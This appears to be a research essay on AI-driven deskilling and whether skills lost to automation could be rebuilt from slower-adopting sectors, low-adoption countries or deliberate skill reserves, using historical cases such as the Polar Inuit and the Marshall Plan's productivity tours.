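Electrification, the standard example of slow diffusion, includes a decade, the 1920s, in which the technology went deep in nearly every manufacturing industry at about the same time. This doesn't show that all sectors moved together, since farming had the smallest productivity gain of the main sectors that decade and many farm households did not get electricity until later. Nor does faster productivity growth show that anyone lost a skill. But a condition common to all industries, such as a fall in price, can lead them to adopt a technology together after a generation of uneven adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the general point that AI's effects may be gradual at first without staying that way.

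There are early signs that people are delegating more to AI. Appel and colleagues sorted conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by how people used it. The share in which users handed over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months to August 2025. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77 per cent of uses were either complete handovers of this kind or automated with some feedback from the user. These figures cover one company's customers, and the mix of customers may have changed over the period. Still, a survey of only whether people used AI would not have shown the change, because existing users can delegate more without the number of users growing.

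### Whether competition will pull the laggards in

Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry to force firms to delegate, and the data so far are weakly consistent with that. Among small businesses whose revenue grew in 2025, 57 per cent used AI frequently, against 29 per cent of those whose revenue was flat, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026). PYMNTS acknowledges that this doesn't show that AI caused the growth. Growing firms may have more money and reason to try new tools. Kinds of business that have been slower to adopt AI are also starting to use it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, owners of firms that sell products were more likely than owners of firms that sell services to have started using AI in the past year, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

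Firms' own expectations are more modest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in surveys of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4 per cent of firms, on net, expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, a much smaller change than handing over most of the work.

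American firms have recently been good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and the adoption rate at the end of June matched that figure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A government study described by TechInformed found that over 20 per cent expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. But these forecasts covered only the next six months and whether a firm would use AI at all, not whether its staff would still know the job in 2035.

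*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey of small businesses that is the closest thing to a direct measure of dependence. Of those using AI, 78 per cent said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would hurt their profits. However, the Chamber represents businesses that would prefer not to have such limits, and slower growth is a much milder harm than being unable to work.

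### Late adopters and those that never adopt

Even if diffusion takes decades, uneven adoption gives only temporary protection unless some sectors never delegate deeply. Suppose that banks lose the ability to assess loans by hand in 2035, and that insurers, who do similar work, lose theirs in 2050. If the AI fails in 2045, insurers can teach bankers, but if it fails in 2055, neither can teach the other. People remember a skill for some time after they stop using it, but this delays both losses equally.

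Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that AI's effects will be slow, which by itself only delays the danger. The delay is still useful because it gives people time to notice what they are losing. For skills to last, some people must keep doing the work. Strict safety rules might ensure this in medicine, as long as governments keep the rules. Some customers might also ensure it by paying for human work. In PYMNTS' survey, 23 per cent of small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14 per cent said they were paid to fix what AI had produced. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI. It is less certain that this would preserve the underlying skill, since AccComp's accountants were in charge of their software and still lost skills.

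### What the slow sectors could teach

Uneven adoption helps with rebuilding only if the sectors that keep their skills have the skills other sectors have lost. In the United States, information, finance, professional services and education use AI most, while construction, transportation and agriculture are among the sectors that use it least. If farming, haulage and construction still ran without AI, they could produce a surplus to support accountants and programmers during the rebuilding, but their workers couldn't teach accounting or programming.

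Sectors that are slow to adopt AI employ some people with the right skills. A construction company has a bookkeeper and perhaps a lawyer, and a lorry firm has somebody who plans its routes. But businesses tend to give this office work to AI first. PYMNTS found that the four most common uses among small businesses are customer service, marketing, bookkeeping and sales. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, according to The Tribune. A building firm could therefore keep its human bricklayers but lose the bookkeeping skills that a bank or an accounting firm might one day need to draw on, and the Census figures would still place it in a slow sector.

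If a sector that adopts AI quickly has to relearn its work, its best teachers will probably be firms in the same sector that have not adopted AI. Even in the information sector, about 60 per cent of businesses reported no AI use in May 2026. Across the economy, firms that employ about two thirds of workers reported no AI use in the winter of 2025–26, although Bonney and colleagues found that staff sometimes use AI where the firm does not. A large accounting firm that has forgotten how to prepare clients' books by hand would learn more from a small practice that still does so than from the construction industry.

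Many of these holdouts are small, which limits how many people they could train. According to Willison, an average of 40.7 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in the surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. Some holdouts may also depend on AI without knowing it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that surveys of individuals can miss AI built into other tools, and surveys of firms probably can too. A firm whose bookkeeping software has acquired an AI feature might tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, yet lose its accounts in the same AI failure as other firms.

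## The reply that countries using little AI keep the expertise

A country that uses little AI still has its own accountants, nurses, tax officials and bank clerks, whereas workers in the sectors at home that are slower to adopt AI mostly know a different trade from the one that was lost. If bankers in one country forgot how to assess a loan by hand, bankers in another might still be doing it every day and could come and teach them.

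At least one whole society has lost skills and got them back from its neighbours. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the Polar Inuit, a small group of hunters in the far northwest of Greenland who lived almost entirely cut off from other people in the early nineteenth century. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew the most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fish spears), and they built their snow houses without the long entrances that keep the heat in. Without bows they couldn't hunt caribou, and without leisters they couldn't catch the char in nearby streams. Their numbers fell. In 1862 they met Inuit who had migrated from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, and were soon making all of these things again.

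According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, the Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks existed, but for about 40 years nobody managed to reinvent one. The kayaks they built after 1862 resembled the broad boats of Baffin Island more than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that the migrants taught them. The date of the loss is less certain, because John Ross, a British naval officer who met the group in 1818, reported that they already had no boats. The epidemic may therefore not explain why the kayaks disappeared, but there is better evidence that the migrants brought them back.

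The migrants were close to ideal teachers. They spoke a related language, hunted the same animals and made their tools from materials that the Polar Inuit also had. They settled and married into the group, which was so small, perhaps one or two hundred people, that a few teachers were enough. They still had their own skills because whatever had happened in Greenland had not affected them. A modern country would need to find teachers who met most of these conditions, from countries that had not delegated the same work.

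### Which countries use little AI

Two companies publish regular estimates of AI use by country. One of them, Microsoft, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft adjusts anonymised data from its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026), the estimate counts people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month.

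In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used AI, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3. Ireland came third with 49.9, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The United States, which makes many of the leading models, had reached only 31.3 per cent in the previous quarter. Bengio and colleagues think it likely that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

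Anthropic measures only the use of Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2 per cent of that population and 1 per cent of the use scores 0.5. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports that Australia led in June 2026 with 6.40, ahead of Singapore and Switzerland, while Brazil scored 0.96 and Haiti 0.14. In the 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues gave Nigeria 0.2 and put Israel first with 7. Israel is no longer in the top five, but some of the movement may come from a change in how Anthropic samples conversations (Anthropic, 2026).

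Neither measure is much use for China, because Anthropic does not offer Claude there and Microsoft's count still omits some newer AI services. Microsoft expects the broader count planned for its next report to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. ETN also notes that the estimates measure use, not expertise. Like the surveys of firms, they cannot show how much work people have handed over.

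Microsoft also compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Il Sole 24 Ore and Infobae. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
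| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the gap between them widened by almost three points while the ratio hardly changed. Claude use has also become slightly more concentrated. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 per cent in an earlier sample.

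The widening gap is weak evidence that poorer countries will keep their skills, because AI use is rising in the South too. If it kept gaining about three points a year, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level in the second half of 2028, a little over three years late. That delay is short compared with a working life. Like a lag between sectors, it only postpones the day when neither can teach the other.

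Some countries are much further behind than the average suggests. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Countries without reliable electricity or internet access will probably work without AI the longest, but they are also the least likely to have the industries that a rich country would want to relearn.

### What those countries could teach

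Nearly every country has bookkeepers, nurses, schoolteachers, farmers and builders. Rarer skills are harder to find outside the countries where people use AI heavily. According to ETN, the rate of AI use is 49.6 per cent in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and 40.6 per cent in South Korea, one of the few makers of advanced memory chips. If their engineers came to depend on AI, Haiti would have no reactor engineers who could help. China has the widest range of industries and would be the obvious place to look, but these estimates capture its AI use worst.

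A low national average can also conceal heavy use among the people other countries would want to hire. India is second in the world in total use of Claude but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). About 45 per cent of the tasks Indian users bring to Claude belong to software jobs, and more than half of the country's use comes from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, where its IT industry is concentrated. India is also the world's largest exporter of IT services, according to an Anthropic brief on the country. A British bank whose staff could no longer maintain its software would probably turn to Indian firms first, and their programmers are among the Indians most likely to have delegated the same work to AI. The national average is a poor measure of these programmers' use, because most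 Indians cannot program.

The same may be true of specialists elsewhere. According to Anthropic's March report, early adopters of AI often have valuable, technical uses for it, and such people still dominate among users in poorer countries. Appel and colleagues found that users in low-adoption countries are also more likely to hand Claude a complete task, even after allowing for the different tasks they bring. In *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, Tarre (2026) reports that 54.5 per cent of use in Australia is collaborative, compared with a world average of 51.4 per cent. These differences are modest and concern one company's customers. Still, if a country's few users are its best engineers and they delegate more, counting users alone would make the country look safer than it is.

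Students matter too, because they will be the teachers in twenty years. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sorted 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot from April to September 2024 by purpose. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in two thirds of countries, and its share was larger in poorer countries. A student in Malawi with few textbooks may learn accounting from a chatbot that she could not have learned otherwise, or she may hand in its answers and learn little. The study did not test what anybody learned. It also covered only people who had returned to the chatbot several times, and low-income countries then accounted for less than 1 per cent of visits to generative AI websites.

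Language differences help preserve expertise in countries that use little AI, but they also make it harder for other countries to use that expertise. AI works best in the languages that are common online. Earlier research cited by Daepp and Slaughter found that countries where other languages predominate had adoption rates 20 per cent lower than their wealth, population and internet access would predict. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million, according to Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. People who work only in Igbo may keep their methods longer, but a German hospital would need interpreters to learn from them. Professionals who studied in English or French would be easier to learn from, but AI also serves them better.

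Equipment and rules can get in the way even when teacher and pupil understand each other. A nurse from a hospital with paper charts could show a ward how to track its patients without software, because paper is cheap. An engineer who balances a power grid by telephone could help much less with a grid that had replaced its manual switches with automatic ones. The Polar Inuit had none of these problems, because they could make a kayak from materials around them.

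The number of teachers may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose a country has to retrain a million bookkeepers, each teacher can train 20 people a year, and 10,000 teachers come from abroad. They train 200,000 people in the first year. Alone, they would need five years to train everyone. But if one in ten of the people they train can then teach, 30,000 teachers train another 600,000 people in the second year, and the job is finished in the third. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how long the skill takes to learn. If each round of training takes four years instead of one, as a nursing degree often does, the same country needs up to twelve years, during which it must rely on others to do the work.

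### Getting the experts to come

Skilled people already move between countries in large numbers. The World Health Organization's *State of the World's Nursing 2025* reports that one in seven nurses worldwide is foreign-born, as are 23 per cent of nurses in high-income countries. A rich country that needed nurses who could work without AI would already have the recruiters, visa rules and language tests to bring them in.

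The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of nurses, mainly because of its history. Catherine Ceniza Choy's *Empire of Care* (2003) traces the migration to American colonial rule, when the United States set up nursing schools in the Philippines that taught in English on American lines. Filipino nurses could therefore work in American hospitals with relatively little retraining. The schools provided a common language and common methods, two of the conditions that are hardest to arrange quickly, though nobody designed them as a reserve for American hospitals to draw on decades later. Nurses who want to work in the United States must still pass its licensing examination.

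Many of the countries that use the least AI have too few nurses for their own patients. The World Health Organization asks governments not to recruit actively from 55 countries with severe shortages of health workers, 37 of them in its African region. A rich country trying to rebuild its hospitals could still offer salaries that persuaded some nurses to leave, but this would worsen shortages in poorer countries, whose governments might try to stop it.

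Governments tried to keep supplies, and in some cases workers, at home in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made every country short of the same things. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports in response, mostly of medical supplies such as masks and ventilators, according to the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Germany and France restricted mask exports in early March, while Italy, a fellow member of the European Union, was asking for equipment. Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, complained that no member state had answered the request. In April the Philippines barred health workers from leaving for new jobs abroad, and it later replaced the ban with an annual limit.

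The breakdown of trade in medical supplies is the best evidence against relying on other countries, because that trade had worked well until every country needed the supplies at once. Some governments also restricted exports before they had many patients, because they feared a shortage. A country that still worked without AI might likewise keep its engineers at home if it thought it would need them soon.

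Unlike masks, expertise isn't used up when a country shares it. An accountant who teaches an Italian to balance the books still knows how to do it, and the sending country loses only the accountant's time. Some countries did send help during the pandemic. Cuba, which had long sent doctors abroad for money and goodwill, sent a team of 52 doctors and nurses to Lombardy in March 2020. China sent medical teams and supplies to Italy the same month, after its own outbreak had eased. Both could help because their outbreaks were not at their worst when Italy's was. If an AI failure hit rich countries and spared those that use little AI, the spared countries could likewise help.

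### Countries that depend on AI they do not use

A country can use very little AI and still depend on it. A clinic in Malawi may keep its records on paper, but its medicines and spare parts come from abroad. If factories, ports and insurers in the exporting countries have delegated their work to AI and the AI fails, the clinic will run short too. Its nurses would still know their jobs, as German nurses did when masks were scarce in 2020, but the shortage would give their government a reason to keep them in the country.

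Imported software creates a closer dependence. Like the surveys of firms, Microsoft's and Anthropic's estimates probably miss AI built into other products, such as a foreign accounting package that a shopkeeper in Nairobi relies on. A more accurate count of the countries able to help would start with what each could still do if its imported software stopped working, which neither company measures.

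The remaining difficulty is that the countries that kept the expertise would mostly have little surplus to send. Appel and colleagues found, in the January 2026 edition of their index, that income per head explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries, so the countries most likely to have kept working methods are mostly poor. During the Marshall Plan, the United States was rich enough to send food, fuel and machines as well as advice. Malawi could send some experienced nurses, but it could not feed and heat a larger country while that country relearned its work.

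## The reply that skills can be kept in reserve on purpose

Poorer countries and sectors slow to adopt AI would keep their skills by accident, and those might not be the skills others needed. A government or company could instead choose the skills it can't do without and pay people to keep practising them. This reserve could include skills that the slower sectors don't use, and no foreign government could withhold it.

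*Position* makes the most direct proposal, the Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. It responds to deskilling and to what the paper calls supersession, in which AI develops abilities beyond current human expertise. The paper argues that together these trends could cause people to lose their power over critical systems, and that research on resilience to advanced AI has not treated this as a strategic problem.

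A reserve is harder to design when AI replaces human methods with new ones. Engineers who know how to balance a power grid by hand can keep practising. But if AI comes to run the grid in ways that no engineer has ever understood, the reserve could preserve only the old method, because there would be no human version of the new one.

Beyond rebuilding, the proposal also aims at "strategic resilience", a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. People must understand what an AI system is doing to overrule it while it is still working, but to replace one that has stopped, they must be able to do the work themselves, perhaps in an older way. The same people might not be able to do both.

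*Position* proposes the reserve as a direction for research and names three subjects that need more study. Threat modelling would establish which losses the reserve should prepare for, since a week's outage and a permanent withdrawal would require different numbers of people. Skill measurement would show whether the reserve's members could still do the work. Policy development would presumably have to decide who employs them and who pays. Until these questions are answered, the proposal can't determine how many people a country should keep in reserve or in which trades.

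### Rules that already keep skills in use

Some industries already keep small reserves of skill, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes several of the rules behind them. The strictest apply to American nuclear reactors, where a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

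The rules for American airline pilots are looser. A pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, but flying by hand for the rest of the journey is only recommended. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual skills and had limited means of finding out how often they flew by hand.

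Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they handled a manual approach than total experience was. The study was observational, but it suggests that people who still do the work make a better reserve than a list of people who used to do it.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require financial firms to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable interruption to each, and stay within that limit during a severe but plausible disruption. Firms decide how to meet these requirements. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that these duties already cover AI, as they do any other technology, but argues that many firms leave it out in practice because the committees that check AI for accuracy and fairness rarely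 share records with the teams that plan for disruption. Shelby infers this from how firms are organised and does not count the firms concerned, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A limit expressed in hours also doesn't cover a gradual loss of accuracy. A model that scores loan applications can answer every request on time while its decisions get steadily worse, because the applicants no longer resemble those it learned from. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before they treat it as broken.

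When that happens, Shelby says, a manual fallback counts only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they use the fallback often enough to keep it viable. One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose chatbot answers customers but whose contact centre can take over all the enquiries. The arrangement is sound as long as the firm keeps the centre staffed, but it might cut those staff if the chatbot does well.

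Under the British approach, a firm may be able to stay within its limits by switching to another AI supplier, without keeping anybody in practice. That would protect it if one supplier failed, but if AI in general became unusable, it could have no practised staff to rebuild with. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, because it requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people with the necessary competence but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

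### Preparing to recover from a serious incident

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers what would happen if authorities had to shut down data centres, networks or power stations to stop an AI system that nobody controlled. The less a society had prepared, the slower and more expensive its recovery would be. A well-prepared society could concentrate on restoring government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains.

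Gruetzemacher's top priorities for preparation are secure supplies of food, medicine and power. These would provide the surplus that rebuilding needs, but not the teachers it also needs. Gruetzemacher mentions the loss of human skills as one way a society might lose control of AI, but does not propose keeping a reserve of skilled people.

Two of Gruetzemacher's points are nevertheless relevant to what a reserve is for. The first is that speed is a poor measure of recovery if the result concentrates power or closes off other choices. The quickest way to recover from an AI failure might be to switch the same system back on, and people who can manage without it give a society time to decide whether to do that. The second is that a government might restore electricity but leave networks disconnected in case a dangerous system returned. A reserve would then need manuals it could use offline.

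### Who pays for people who are seldom needed

A reserve costs money every year and is useful only when something goes wrong. FPRI's *The US Is Not Built for War or Peace* (2026), a think tank's analysis of American industry, describes how firms that competed on price came to treat spare capacity as waste.

*Managing the Human Fallback* describes an additional problem with skills, drawing on the economist Gary Becker. If a firm pays to teach a skill that other employers also want, the worker can leave for a better wage before the firm gets its money back. A rival can avoid the cost of training by hiring workers who already have the skill. More reliable AI further weakens the motive to train, because the firm expects to need its people less often.

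Firms may also bear only part of the harm when things go wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* simulates an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find them unaided. If the organisation bears the full cost of missed errors, its staff find 50 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. If it bears 30 per cent of the cost, they find 23 per cent.

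Making organisations pay for all the harm would not be enough, however. With a much better checker, even the simulated organisation that bears the full cost lets manual practice lapse completely. It catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works but 21.5 per cent when it first fails, compared with 75.0 per cent for an organisation with a weak checker. Practice lapses without anyone being careless, because the better checker makes human skill worth less on ordinary days, which far outnumber failures. The numbers are illustrative, but the simulation shows why voluntary reserves might shrink as AI improves.

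*Managing the Human Fallback* argues that workers prefer jobs that build their skills, so firms that can't outbid each other on pay may compete by keeping people involved in the work. But this gives firms the most reason to invest in workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so beginners could miss out. In some versions of the paper's model, one firm builds skills and the other draws on the shared pool of workers, which is unfair to the first firm but keeps the skills in existence.

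Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage if AI accidents become common, because countries and firms will then compete on AI's benefits minus the damage from accidents. A late adopter that handles failures well could overtake an early one that doesn't. The argument relies on hypothetical scenarios and best fits frequent, moderate failures. Skills kept in reserve for one enormous failure would give no such advantage until it happened.

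Governments could also make competitors share the cost of training. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests that governments should favour suppliers that maintain apprenticeships when awarding contracts, and require companies to disclose training spending and job cuts linked to AI. A supplier that trained people would then be less likely to lose public contracts to a cheaper one that didn't.

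A legal minimum level of skill might be affordable because AI also saves money. In the checker simulation, the combined cost of errors and maintaining skills falls from 1.835 units per period with the weakest checker to 0.701 with the best. Requiring staff to be able to find at least half of all errors unaided adds 0.106 to the cost with the best checker, bringing it to 0.807, which is still less than half the cost with the weakest. Finding half the errors is a much lower standard than doing all the work, so a full reserve would cost more. A national law would also not bind foreign competitors, who could keep the whole saving.

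### Keeping up with changing methods

A reserve of skills can go out of date. An AccComp accountant who had learned the manual method in 2008 and then put it aside would still have needed to learn the current tax rules in 2015. FPRI makes a similar criticism of American defence policy, arguing that stockpiles soften a shock but cannot rebuild the capacity to produce.

The reactor rules avoid this by having operators practise on the plant as it is now. Other employers could do the same by having staff handle some current cases without AI. Even a modest share may help. In the simulation in *The enrichment paradox*, people required to do one task in five by hand keep nearly twice as much skill as those with no such requirement. Exercises can replace some of this practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites research in which simulation-based training with deliberate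 practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training, but notes that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

People can practise on current cases only while they can do the current job by hand. Once AI has moved to methods they can't follow, keeping skills in reserve means preserving an older method and its tools. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. Without the old rules, nothing can take over when the model fails, but if the firm keeps them, somebody must go on updating them because criminals will change their methods.

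An old method can still be good enough if the equipment allows it. A hospital that goes back to paper charts will be slower, but it will still treat patients.

### Enough people to restart the work

Supervising AI takes far fewer people than doing its work. If ten clerks oversee a system that does the work of a thousand, they could do only 1 per cent of that work by hand if the system stopped. A firm could therefore have an experienced person in charge of every process and still be unable to continue without the system.

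A reserve must also last until help arrives. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* works through an example in which an organisation needs one unit of skill at all times, loses 10 per cent of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after a failure. If it starts with one unit, it will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the first trainees are ready. To have one unit left at that point, it must start with

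1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 units.

More generally, the starting stock must be 1/q^(L−1) times the requirement, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. If training took ten periods instead of four, the organisation would need about 2.58 units. It would need less if trainees were already on their way, or if the staff kept up their skills by working through the failure. The paper concludes that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve". *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives another reason to act early, because its model, like Lambiotte's, shows hysteresis.

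Restarting a whole sector also requires teachers, who can't do the work while they are teaching. In the earlier example of a million bookkeepers, 10,000 teachers completed the retraining in the third year. A reserve of 1 per cent might therefore be enough for bookkeeping, if the country could manage with very little of it in the meantime. People can't wait that long for essential services such as water, so a reserve for these would need enough people to run a basic service from the first day, and others to teach.

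Society could reduce the number by accepting lower standards for a while. In the checker simulation, staff may at first wrongly flag up to 5 per cent of sound work. If that limit rises to 20 per cent, the organisation that let its practice lapse catches 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 per cent, but its staff also hold up more good work. An organisation could also postpone some decisions or suspend a service, but it would have to know beforehand which ones could wait.

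### Practising for something nobody expects

People may stop taking practice seriously if the AI has worked well for years. AccComp never assessed what its accountants knew, and the FAA had no good way to tell whether airlines followed its advice. A hospital could likewise record that a doctor had reviewed every scan when the doctor had only clicked to approve the AI's findings.

The usual answer is to test what people can do. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests planting known errors in otherwise sound work and seeing whether staff find them without the AI. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* recommends regular unaided tests on unfamiliar tasks, because those are the tasks people will face if the AI fails on an unusual case. Pilots and reactor operators already accept such tests as a condition of their jobs.

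Tests can miss a slow decline. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, a test could distinguish a team that finds half of all errors from one that finds nine tenths, but it could not reliably detect a slow loss of skill over a single period. That would take more cases, longer gaps between tests or results combined from many people. Planted errors also test only whether staff can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

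A drill in one firm also takes place while everything around it is working. A bank that spends a day practising without its AI still has electricity, telephones and a payroll, all of which may depend on AI by then. None of these rules requires several sectors to practise working without AI at the same time.

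## What the Marshall Plan drew from intact American industry

Western Europe after the Second World War is the best-known case of a society that rebuilt with outside help. Much of the region was short of food, fuel and usable railways, while the war had left American factories undamaged. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States sent Europe surplus goods, tools and teachers, the three things a damaged society can draw from an intact one. It is much less clear that Europe needed them to recover.

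The plan provided about $13.3 billion between 1948 and 1951, or $143 billion at 2017 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). Sixteen countries accepted the American invitation in 1947, and West Germany joined in 1949 (Wasser and Dolfman, *BLS and the Marshall Plan*, 2005). These seventeen countries had about 270 million people, so the aid came to roughly $49 per person over the whole period.

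In December 1947, before the Marshall Plan began, Congress approved $522 million to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter with surplus food and fuel. The plan then paid for more food and fuel, as well as machinery, which Europeans could not buy themselves because they had too few dollars and private lenders would not lend them the rest. By the end of 1951, western Europe's industrial output was 55 per cent higher than in 1947 and 41 per cent higher than in 1938, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014). Farm output recovered more slowly, to nearly 10 per cent above its 1938 level. Recovery followed the aid, but these figures do not show how much of it the aid caused.

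### What the visitors saw

The teaching began with a dispute about what was wrong with European industry. In May 1948 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sent James Silberman, who led its work on productivity, to England and then France. He studied 35 English factories and 16 French ones, and concluded that poor management was a bigger problem than war damage. Europeans mostly blamed the war, but Silberman pointed out that their output per person had already fallen far behind America's before it started. In a 1991 interview excerpted by Shao, he recalled thinking that Europeans were wasting the aid on technology "perhaps thirty years behind" that of the United States.

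The BLS was well placed to help because its staff visited more than 3,000 American factories a year to measure productivity. It produced reports for European readers on individual plants, showing how many hours of work a product took in the whole plant, in each department and at each important step. A manager in Lyon could compare these figures with his own and see where his plant was losing time.

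About 24,000 Europeans also went on 1,500 study tours of American industry between 1952 and 1958, according to Michela Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023). A team usually had 15 to 20 managers from different countries but the same narrow industry, and it travelled for four to six weeks with a project manager, a secretary and an interpreter. In a typical week, the managers spent three days in factories and three days travelling and writing reports. The organisers chose plants whose products Europeans could sell at home and whose size a European firm might reach within ten years. The hosts showed their current methods, though sometimes not their newest ones.

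Each team then wrote a technical report with photographs, blueprints, diagrams of the production process and figures on output and idle machines. These reports, along with American digests for supervisors and workers, gave people who never left Europe some of the knowledge the visitors had gained. American experts also visited participating firms for up to three years afterwards.

Giorcelli puts the cost of the teaching at $300 million in 2020 prices, or 1.5 per cent of Marshall Plan spending. The two figures do not agree, because $300 million is only about 0.2 per cent of the $130 billion she gives as the plan's total, but by either figure the teaching was a very small part of the spending.

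Firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy that sent teams on the tours claimed that the programme had raised their productivity by 5 to 10 per cent a year. Silberman and his co-authors later wrote that many firms had raised productivity by 25 per cent within a year of a team's return, with almost no new equipment. But these claims came from people who had taken part in the programme or run it, and nobody at the time compared the firms with similar firms that had not sent teams.

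### The Italian firms that missed out

A budget cut later made such a comparison possible in Italy. Giorcelli (2019) used it in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* to study how the American help affected the firms that received it.

The Americans planned a trial in five Italian regions, followed by a national programme. In 1951 manufacturers there with 10 to 250 employees could apply to send managers to the United States, to borrow money for American machines, or both. Of the 6,065 eligible firms, 3,624 applied, and the reviewers rejected only 30. In December 1951 the United States cut the budget because it needed money for the Korean War. It limited the trial to one province in each region (Monza, Vicenza, Pisa, Salerno and Palermo) and never extended it to the rest of the country.

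The cut left two groups of firms that had asked for the same help without knowing that only some would get it. Giorcelli's online appendix shows that the chosen provinces were similar to the others in their regions in bomb damage, earlier Marshall aid and employment. Firms in the two groups had been growing at about the same rate since 1946. Later differences between the groups were therefore probably due to the programme.

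The managers' trips lasted 8 to 12 weeks, longer than the usual tour, according to Giorcelli's 2016 draft of the study. They worked beside American managers three days a week and attended classes on the other working days. They learned to maintain machines regularly, keep track of orders, train workers and market their products, using methods adapted from the American government's wartime courses for factory supervisors. Francesco Sartori, whose family name was on a woollen mill near Vicenza, went in 1953 and reported that Italian workers usually put in twice the hours of American ones and got half as much done.

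The machines were often far better than any on sale in Europe. An American bottle-washer cleaned up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European one cleaned about 17. Firms that bought machines paid 5.5 per cent interest on their loans, compared with a national average of 9 per cent. They also sent engineers and technicians to the United States for four to seven weeks to learn to use them.

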